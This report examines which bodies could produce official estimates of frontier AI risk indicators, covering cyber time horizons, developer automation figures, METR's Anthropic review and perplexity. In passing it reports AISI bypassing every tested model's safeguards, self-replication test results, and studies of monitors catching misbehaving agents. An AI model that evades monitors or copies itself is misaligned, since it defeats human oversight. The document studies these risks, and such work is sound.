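# Who should produce official estimates of frontier AI risk indicators

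## What risk indicators are and what makes an estimate official

Governments have started to quote numbers about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, to explain their concerns about it. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did so on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior members of Parliament that questions prime ministers. He told them AI was near a "tipping point". He relied on findings from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and read out a sentence from de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI's two directors wrote to brief him.

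In that sentence, which appears in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors warned that people's ability to oversee and control AI may not keep up with its growing capabilities if things continue as they are, though they called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months, and that they had no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

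The business outlet Inc. Russia summarised the evidence behind this. The directors drew on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed almost six eight-hour days' worth of AI work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors inferred that AI progress could speed up considerably as early as 2027. They acknowledged that they did not know when or by how much, that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress, and that many of the statistics were the developers' own internal estimates. The warning about AI companies that the prime minister passed on was therefore based in good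 part on figures from those companies.

Other figures behind his remarks came from government bodies. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI had found that the length of cyber task AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February in under five months. It also found that the strongest models since then were improving even faster. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

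The hearing included test results, trends, and warnings about the future. These are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

### From a test result to a forecast

The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, spent five months building a simulated network, Zero Energy, to test whether an AI model can break into a company's computer network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

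This is a raw measurement, a record of what particular models did under particular conditions. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* points out that there was no human defence team. AISI also disclosed a configuration mistake, described in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended, though no login credentials. An alert security team and a correct setup might have lowered the score and are very unlikely to have raised it.

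An indicator is a quantity that somebody measures repeatedly because they think it tracks danger. Zero Energy in its present form would make a poor indicator, since a model that wins 12 times out of 12 already has the highest possible score and a better model could only match it. AISI has another measure that can keep rising, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a version in which the success rate is 80% and each model may use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI uses a series of these horizons to calculate a doubling time, the period in which the horizon doubles.

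In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If a model has a one-hour horizon today, the slower trend would take its successors to about 2.8 hours after one year and 8 hours after two, while the faster trend would take them to about 5.9 hours and roughly 34 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its set of tasks as "narrow" and reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend. By the time of Burnham's hearing, ITPro was reporting the faster pace without mentioning that uncertainty, though AISI may have had more data by then.

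The NCSC's count of AI-assisted attacks could also serve as an indicator, and it is closer to actual harm, but somebody has to decide which attacks AI assisted. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, hackers forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in late November, and before investigators had finished their work, Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. A count based on such judgements can rise because attacks have changed or because investigators have become quicker to suspect AI.

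None of these numbers is a risk estimate. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a doubling time measures neither. To turn a doubling time into a risk estimate, an analyst has to assume how many attackers can get hold of a model without its safeguards, how often they gain a first foothold, how often defenders notice in time, and how much harm a successful intrusion does. AISI named several of these barriers when it published the Zero Energy result. A risk estimate would be something like "a 10% chance that an AI-run attack closes a British hospital for a week in 2027" (an invented figure). According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the NCSC warned that an attacker might now be able to compromise a portion of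 UK business networks. That warning is a good reason for a company to check its defences, but it gives neither a probability nor a severity.

There may be no good way to do better at the moment. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, and participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk were lacking. They also worried that AI companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold that would oblige them to act. The survey is two years old, but nothing in the handling of Zero Energy suggests that reliable methods now exist. This is presumably why ministers quote indicators instead of risk estimates.

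A forecast is a claim about a future measurement, indicator or harm. AISI had forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reported that AISI also thinks comparable abilities may appear in 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The failed forecast was still well made, because it named an event and a deadline, so everybody could see that it was wrong. The sentence that Burnham read to the committee has no date or probability, and it's hard to say what would count against it. The NCSC's advice that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years has a deadline, but the advice may still have been sound if no attack comes.

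### Monitoring as a routine

Routine monitoring means measuring the same thing by the same method each time and publishing the results on dates fixed in advance. National inflation figures work like this, but much of the published work on frontier AI does not, often for good reasons.

Some of it is one-off research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which examined mechanisms and doesn't need to be repeated every quarter. Repeating a measurement is valuable when the goal is to track change. For instance, AISI reports that recent open-weight models match the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, while through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. Together, the two ranges are evidence that the lead of closed models is shrinking, provided that AISI measured both in the same way.

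Other work informs a decision about a single model. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to two models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, and that it had used this access to identify risks in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If such a test decides whether a company may release a model, it has to happen when the model is ready, so its timing depends on the company's launch plans. The testers are also looking for the worst that the model can do, so they will want to use the hardest test available and change it when models start to do well on it.

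That habit suits release testing, but it makes a series of estimates hard to compare over time. AISI plans to tighten the network isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The new version should be a better test, but its success rate will not be comparable with this year's unless AISI also reruns the old version. The time horizon has the same problem, though it is harder to see. If AISI gave models more than 2.5 million tokens, horizons would probably lengthen even if no model had improved, and a reader who saw only the headline figure would mistake that for progress.

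Fixed publication dates also matter, because they tell outsiders when to expect an estimate. AISI wrote that it had made its 4.7-month estimate "internally" in February, and it published the post explaining that estimate after reporting on Mythos Preview in April. The wait may have been innocent, since researchers often hold back results until they are sure. But if AISI had announced a publication date beforehand, outsiders could have asked about a delay.

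*Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes AISI's role as deepening the understanding of frontier AI risks, working with companies and the national security community, and making risk evaluation more rigorous. AISI publishes regular reports, but a duty to maintain a defined series of indicators would be a further commitment, which the minister's description does not include.

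### Two meanings of "official"

In everyday use, a figure is official when a government publishes or adopts it. Burnham made AISI's doubling times official in this sense when he relied on them before a parliamentary committee. His office arguably did the same for Anthropic's 26% when it published the letter.

British law defines the term more narrowly. Under section 6 of the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, statistics are official mainly because of who produces them. The producers are the UK Statistics Authority (which the Act calls the Statistics Board), government departments, the devolved administrations in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and anyone else acting on behalf of the Crown. Ministers can add other statistics by order. The section sets no standard of quality or importance and does not define what counts as a statistic. Official statistics fall within the Authority's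 remit, and a statutory code of practice can apply to them.

AISI describes itself as a directorate, and therefore part, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On a plain reading of section 6, a doubling time calculated by AISI's staff is thus an official statistic. The main reason for doubt is that departments routinely publish numbers as research or management information without treating them as official statistics, and a doubling time from an experimental test suite looks much like research. The government's handling of the estimate adds to the doubt. AISI published it in a blog post, and the prime minister's office filed the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) under "Correspondence", although the government's website has a separate heading for research and statistics.

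Most likely, then, the Act's wording covers AISI's doubling times and the government has not been treating them as covered. Only the department's senior statistician or the Authority could settle the question. Anthropic's 26% is an easier case because the company produced it, and a department presumably does not become the producer of a number by repeating it.

If unpaid university researchers calculated the same doubling time from the same data, the Act would not cover their figure unless a minister added it by order or the researchers were acting on behalf of the Crown.

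### Three arrangements and four tests

A government that wants such figures regularly can get them in three broad ways. The first is to rely on volunteer academics, whom it neither employs nor pays for the work. Britain did this during the Covid-19 pandemic for the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. SPI-M-O, a mainly academic modelling group, produced the estimates until July 2021. The second is to have an agency's own employees produce the figures, as Britain did when the UK Health Security Agency took over the R estimates. In AI, AISI is an agency of this type, and so is its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI's budget of about $10 million a year is roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping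 point* (2026). The third is to combine the two. For example, an agency might hold the confidential data and publish the result, while outside groups run their own calculations or check the agency's.

Four tests help in comparing them. The first is continuity, which is whether the series will still appear, by the same method, after key people leave or a ministry is reorganised. Ministries do get reorganised. In September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister at a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), while AISI's website still named the older department.

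Producers are independent if they can choose their method and publish an unwelcome figure on time without permission from anyone with a stake in the result, such as a minister, an AI developer or a donor.

Accountability means that an identifiable person has to explain the number and correct it when it is wrong. It can be weak even where it formally exists. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), another Commons committee, complained to AISI in September that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, although the committee did know whom to write to.

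Expertise means that the people doing the work can run and interpret tests on current models. People with that expertise can still be wrong. AISI misjudged how long the Zero Energy test would last and made a mistake in setting it up, but building such a test takes considerable skill, and noticing the mistake takes additional skill.

These tests can conflict, as they did with the November letter. 10 Downing Street announced that Burnham had asked AISI to publish it that afternoon, the day of his committee appearance. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI had also shared the Zero Energy findings with him before he spoke. The public saw them a day after his statement. There is no sign that anybody altered a finding. But AISI answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament, and that same line of authority allowed a prime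 minister to choose when the letter came out. A volunteer professor with the same figures could have published them on any day, but she could also have stopped doing the work, and a minister would have had no authority to make her continue.

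## Who measures frontier AI now

Nobody who measures frontier AI today appears to have a legal duty to publish an indicator on a fixed date. Governments can quote from separate series that government institutes, nonprofits and AI companies each started for their own reasons. Some of this work is careful, but few producers use a common standard of measurement, and several indicators have only one producer.

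### Government institutes

The closest thing to a public government series is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, which combines results from two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks appears in this report, along with results from many other AISI tests. In late 2023 the best models completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers (self-replication), success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan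 for recovering a virus in a laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI also got around the safeguards of every system it tested, though for some kinds of malicious request one model took 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier.

For most of these figures, each model attempted each task ten times, and the charts show the best result so far. AISI did not name the models, because it wanted to show trends rather than rank companies, and it withheld details of the most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. These reasons are sensible, but without that information outsiders can't check any of the results in the charts.

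AISI thinks it may have underestimated the models' maximum capabilities, because it often could not fine-tune them (train them further for a task) and did not give them all the computing time they could have used. For some models from before 2025, AISI also tested a later version but plotted the result at the date of the first release. This makes those models look better than they were at release, and makes progress since then look slower than it was.

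The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announced that the Frontier AI Trends Report was becoming a regular publication. It cautioned that the results were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that ministers would use the report to inform policy. The government gave no dates for future editions, and the AI Security Institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 has dozens of separate studies but no second edition.

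Some of the newer studies could grow into series. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported on how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. AISI had been tracking the relevant properties in its pre-release tests since May, and many of them were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Without a fixed series, it is easy to compare estimates that measure different things. In December 2025 AISI estimated that open-source models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and in July 2026 it reported a lag of four to seven months. The December range came from other organisations' data on general ability, with a lag of four months on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and eight months on METR's time horizons. The July range came from AISI's own cyber tests, on which the lag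 had shrunk, although comparing the two ranges would suggest that almost nothing had changed.

AISI's cyber time horizon has remained more comparable across publications. The Trends Report used a 50% success rate and the May 2026 update used 80%, but AISI had calculated its November 2025 estimate both ways and got eight months each time. However, AISI is running out of tests that are hard enough. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. AISI reported in the May update that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI will need longer tasks to continue the series, and linking their results to the old ones will raise the same difficulty as the next version of Zero Energy.

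The American institute has a wide mandate, but its public output has so far been rather narrow. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now CAISSI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists the duties the Commerce Department gave it in 2025, including voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and assessments of American and "adversary" systems and of the state of international competition. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing.

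By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Officials had also renegotiated older agreements with developers, according to the same announcement, to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, which a later secretary could presumably change.

Only some of this work is public, and the prominent examples concern Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put a newer model, which the centre tested in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. This time the centre combined benchmarks from five domains into one scale, on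 which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have a 75% chance with 200 more points and a 90% chance with 400 more.

That scale could support a proper series, since it places American and Chinese models on one chart over time, but its results are disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts the centre's chart, which shows the gap between the two countries widening, with the Artificial Analysis index, which shows it holding roughly steady. AISI's cyber tests, which included the same DeepSeek model, gave a shorter lag than the centre's eight months. These results may all be right, because a model can be further behind in one domain than in another. The gap mainly measures competition and only indirectly measures danger, which fits the centre's mandate.

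CAISSI's other recent products are measurement tools. It developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it in October 2026. Overall accuracy was about 50%, and the best model reached roughly 67%. Models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The questions are secret so that developers can't train on them, which makes the test worth repeating. On 24 November CAISSI also asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than without it. If other testers adopt the guide, their results should become easier to compare, which may be more useful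 than another evaluation by CAISSI.

### Nonprofits and research firms

METR, an American nonprofit, publishes the best-known time horizon, which is for software tasks. It has no public mandate, but it has become something of a standard-setter because AISI adopted its method. METR adds results as new models come out and publishes them model by model, so others can make their own calculations. AISI used these results to calculate that the software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if it included Mythos Preview.

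The firm Lyptus Research has applied METR's method to cyberattacks with the help of ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's comparable estimate was 4.7 months. The two are reassuringly close, given that Lyptus used a 50% success rate, a different set of tasks and a slightly smaller token budget. This is one of the few cases where a government estimate can be compared with an outside one.

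The research group Epoch AI works on the problem that AISI met with Zero Energy, which is that no single test stays hard for long. Nor would today's hard tests have told anybody much about the models of 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore puts results from many benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the mathematics for a companion index that covers only maths tests. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

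σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1 and a model's ability equals the difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With one more unit of ability, the chance is 73%, and with two it is 88%. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, which puts two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

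An index like this can continue for years while its component tests change. But its scores have no plain meaning (nobody can picture a model that scores 150), and they depend on which tests are included. Epoch's April 2026 analysis found strong evidence that progress had sped up on its general index, METR's time horizon and the maths index. The trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, was about two to three times as fast as for other models. A fourth measure, built from a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. It also warned that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and companies can easily train for better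 marks. If a government adopted the index as its official measure of danger, that measure would also be weighted towards those subjects.

### Scientific panels

Panels of scientists mostly read and weigh other people's measurements rather than taking their own, though many people will think of them first as an authoritative source on AI risk.

The largest team produces the International AI Safety Report (2026), whose second edition appeared on 3 February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Because AI changes quickly, the team also publishes updates between editions. According to the report's *Second Key Update* (2025), the panel gives only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy.

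It isn't clear how many of these people receive a fee and how many volunteer. Government nominees presumably take part as part of their salaried jobs, and professors presumably keep their university pay. Academics supplied much of the judgement, but the work was never purely voluntary, because AISI, a government institute, coordinated the interim edition in 2024.

The United Nations also has a panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The European Union's panel, established under Article 68 of its AI Act, consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. They can help develop evaluation methods and formally alert the office if they suspect that a model poses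 a concrete risk across the Union. Neither panel is tasked with running the same test every quarter.

A newer report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is the first of a planned annual series. It has co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge and contributors from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Its writing group compiled data from DeepSeek, Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and other sources for a chart of AI capabilities. Using existing data is reasonable, but if two panels agree that capabilities are rising quickly and both took their figures from Epoch, their agreement rests on a single measurement.

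The World Internet Conference group produced one set of scores itself, rating how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI. It used 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Repeating the scoring every year would be useful, but it would measure how well governments have prepared rather than AI itself.

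The UN and EU panels thus have the clearest legal footing in this field, but they don't take the measurements. Another body would have to run the tests for an official series, though a panel could still contribute a lot by reviewing the method or judging whether a jump in the numbers is real.

### What developers disclose about themselves

Some of the most important data exist only inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures of how fast AI is advancing and how well people are keeping control of it. The news site Infobae reports the figures.

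One is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads. This was the 26% figure that reached the British prime minister. Claude had some part in more than 90% of the work, so the figure depends heavily on how "leads" is defined.

Another concerns the monitoring of AI agents. Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. It tracked how much of their activity its monitors covered, how quickly the monitors reacted and how often they escalated a case. The monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. A lower rate next year could mean that the agents behaved better or that the monitors became less effective, and the findings of Taylor and colleagues are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

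Anthropic also calculated that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Safety work made up 12% of the tasks that people did with the help of AI agents. Anthropic noted that safety research may need less computing power than training a frontier model. The 6% figure covers a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. If a large training run started or ended around then, the percentage could have changed substantially without any change in the safety work.

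OpenAI measures automation too, in a different unit. In early September it put the figure at 3.1 days of machine work for each day a researcher worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The figure in the letter to Burnham in November was almost six. There is no agreed way to convert days of machine work into days of a researcher's work. If they were equal, which is surely wrong, the September figure would mean that AI was doing about 76% of the work at OpenAI, against 26% at Anthropic. Each company's series may well show its own trend correctly, but comparing them can't show which company is further along.

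### OpenAI's proposal for a common measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It applies to pretraining, when a model learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text.

To calculate log-perplexity, a developer runs the model on text it has not seen, records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages −ln *p* over all the tokens. A lower figure is better. OpenAI's figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for recent models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. Pachocki saw groundbreaking results in mathematics begin at 0.76, which corresponds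 to a probability of about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

OpenAI's proposed perplexity score is attractive because it can plot GPT-3.5 and the company's newest model on one line, while benchmarks are often replaced. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal doesn't specify an initial limit or a date.

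Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses whatever happens after pretraining, which is a large gap if it is used to gauge danger. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in the newsletter thezvi that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. Models learned to reason step by step in those years, but a regulator who tracked only perplexity would have thought that OpenAI was making no progress.

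Scores per token are hard to compare between companies because their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can differ. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, so that the values of −ln *p* add up to 300 for each. One company's tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other's into 250. The first model scores 300/300, or 1.00, and the second 300/250, or 1.20. The second looks worse only because its tokens are longer and each one is harder to guess. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own line may have a break for the same reason, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

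Developers can fix this part of the problem by dividing by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens, and reporting bits per byte. Both models in the example would then score about 0.43. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested this change.

Test data is the harder problem. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. A rival model trained on less code would do worse on that text even if it were equally capable overall, and OpenAI concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for a similar reason. A rival model trained on the test text itself would score misleadingly well. Most rivals can't run the test at all, because the code is private. Microsoft, which uses the same tokenizer, ran it with OpenAI's permission, and its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case.

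A fair comparison would need varied text that no developer had trained on or could see. A government institute or a nonprofit would be better suited to keeping that text secret than any of the competing developers.

### Which indicators have only one producer

The table leaves out the panels, since they take few measurements of their own.

| Indicator | Producer | Frequency so far | Legal duty to publish |
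|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizon | AISI; Lyptus Research | AISI: estimates in November 2025 and February 2026, update in May 2026; Lyptus: one study | None known |
| Software time horizon | METR | As new models come out | None known |
| General capability index | Epoch AI; Artificial Analysis | As new results come in | None known |
| Lag of Chinese or open models | AISI; CAISSI; Artificial Analysis | Irregular | None known; CAISSI must assess international competition, with no timetable |
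| Self-replication skills and strength of safeguards | AISI | One Trends Report, December 2025 | None known |
| How easily monitors can catch AI agents | AISI | One report, December 2026 | None known |
| Dual-use chemistry (DualChem) | Scale AI with CAISSI | Once, October 2026 | None known |
| Share of AI research led by AI | Anthropic | Figures for February and August 2026 | None known |
| Decisions blocked by agent monitors | Anthropic | Once, September 2026 | None known |
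| Share of research computing spent on safety | Anthropic | One week in July 2026 | None known |
| Machine work per researcher day | OpenAI | Figures in September and November 2026 | None known |
| Log-perplexity | OpenAI; Microsoft for one model | One release, with figures back to GPT-3.5 | None known |

More than one independent producer estimates cyber time horizons, general ability and the lag of Chinese or open models. Two producers measure perplexity, but both used OpenAI's test text. Every other indicator in the table seems to have only one producer. These include the indicators closest to the fears in AISI's letter to the prime minister, namely AI that speeds up its own development and AI that people can no longer oversee.

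A second producer would be easier to find for some of these indicators than for others. Another laboratory could build its own self-replication tests if it had the money and the models. But recalculating the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads would require Anthropic's internal records.

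## How estimators get access to models and company data

Many indicators require much less access than Anthropic's 26% figure, which relied on internal records. METR and Epoch AI can extend their main series whenever a developer starts selling access to a new model, as long as the developer accepts them as customers. A university group could do the same if it could pay for the tokens.

Estimators still get better results with the developer's help. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange. Testing with the safeguards on measures what a typical user could get out of the model, and may badly underestimate what someone who stole it could do. Researchers who study how easily a monitor can catch a misbehaving agent also want the model's raw chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Developers often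 hide this from customers.

Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. For the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw chains of thought. METR wanted to assess the danger from AI agents working inside those companies, which it could not have done with released models.

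Other indicators require a company's records. The share of computing power that goes to safety work and the number of agent decisions blocked by monitors both come from Anthropic's own accounts. Records of incidents outside the companies are more scattered. When hackers attack a government department, the department knows what damage they did, but the developer may be the only one who can see that they used its model. The NCSC can count attacks from victims' reports, but it would sometimes need the developer's logs to be confident about which attacks involved AI.

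### Why released models give a late picture

Developers use their newest models internally before they sell them. When METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, the company had at least three recent unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training one in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October.

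If public models trail internal ones by a constant amount of time, estimates based on public models understate the current level but still give the right growth rate. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months and the best public model is always three months behind the best internal one. The internal model's horizon is then about 1.6 times as long (2^(3/4.7)), but both horizons double at the same speed.

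If the gap between companies' internal models and their public ones changes, the estimated growth rate is wrong too. If the gap widens from three months to six over a year, the public models show only nine months of progress in twelve, and a true doubling time of 4.7 months appears to be 6.3. An official series built on public models would then show a slowdown when companies were only holding models back for longer, perhaps because those models were dangerous.

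Anthropic's figures changed less. The company had earlier estimated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, that its models had been improving about 1.7 times as fast as before. Adding the newer internal models raised this to about 1.9, a small difference next to the uncertainty in either number. But Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without lastingly speeding up. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

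### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second figure comes from the deepest outside review of a frontier developer so far. METR's team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team wanted to know whether progress at the company had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and what might prevent progress from speeding up further.

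Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the speed-up met METR often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR could hardly have understood the data without them, but it therefore relied on the company's employees to explain the company's numbers. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive subjects.

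METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff held this view, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

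The main published evidence is scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the statistical error within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

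When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. It suggested two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If a company's score rises by 10 points a year and then by 19, its pace has grown by a factor of 1.9. If the early scores were misleading and the true starting pace was 13.6 points a year, the factor is only 1.4. A government that wanted an indicator for frontier AI as a whole might well prefer the 1.4, because it isn't tied to one company's history.

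METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found these answers hard to interpret. If people were 12 times as productive and the models were improving only twice as fast, much of the extra work must have gone into things that don't limit progress. It seems more likely that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

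METR saw no significant evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, so it was not confident in this conclusion.

### What the redactions removed

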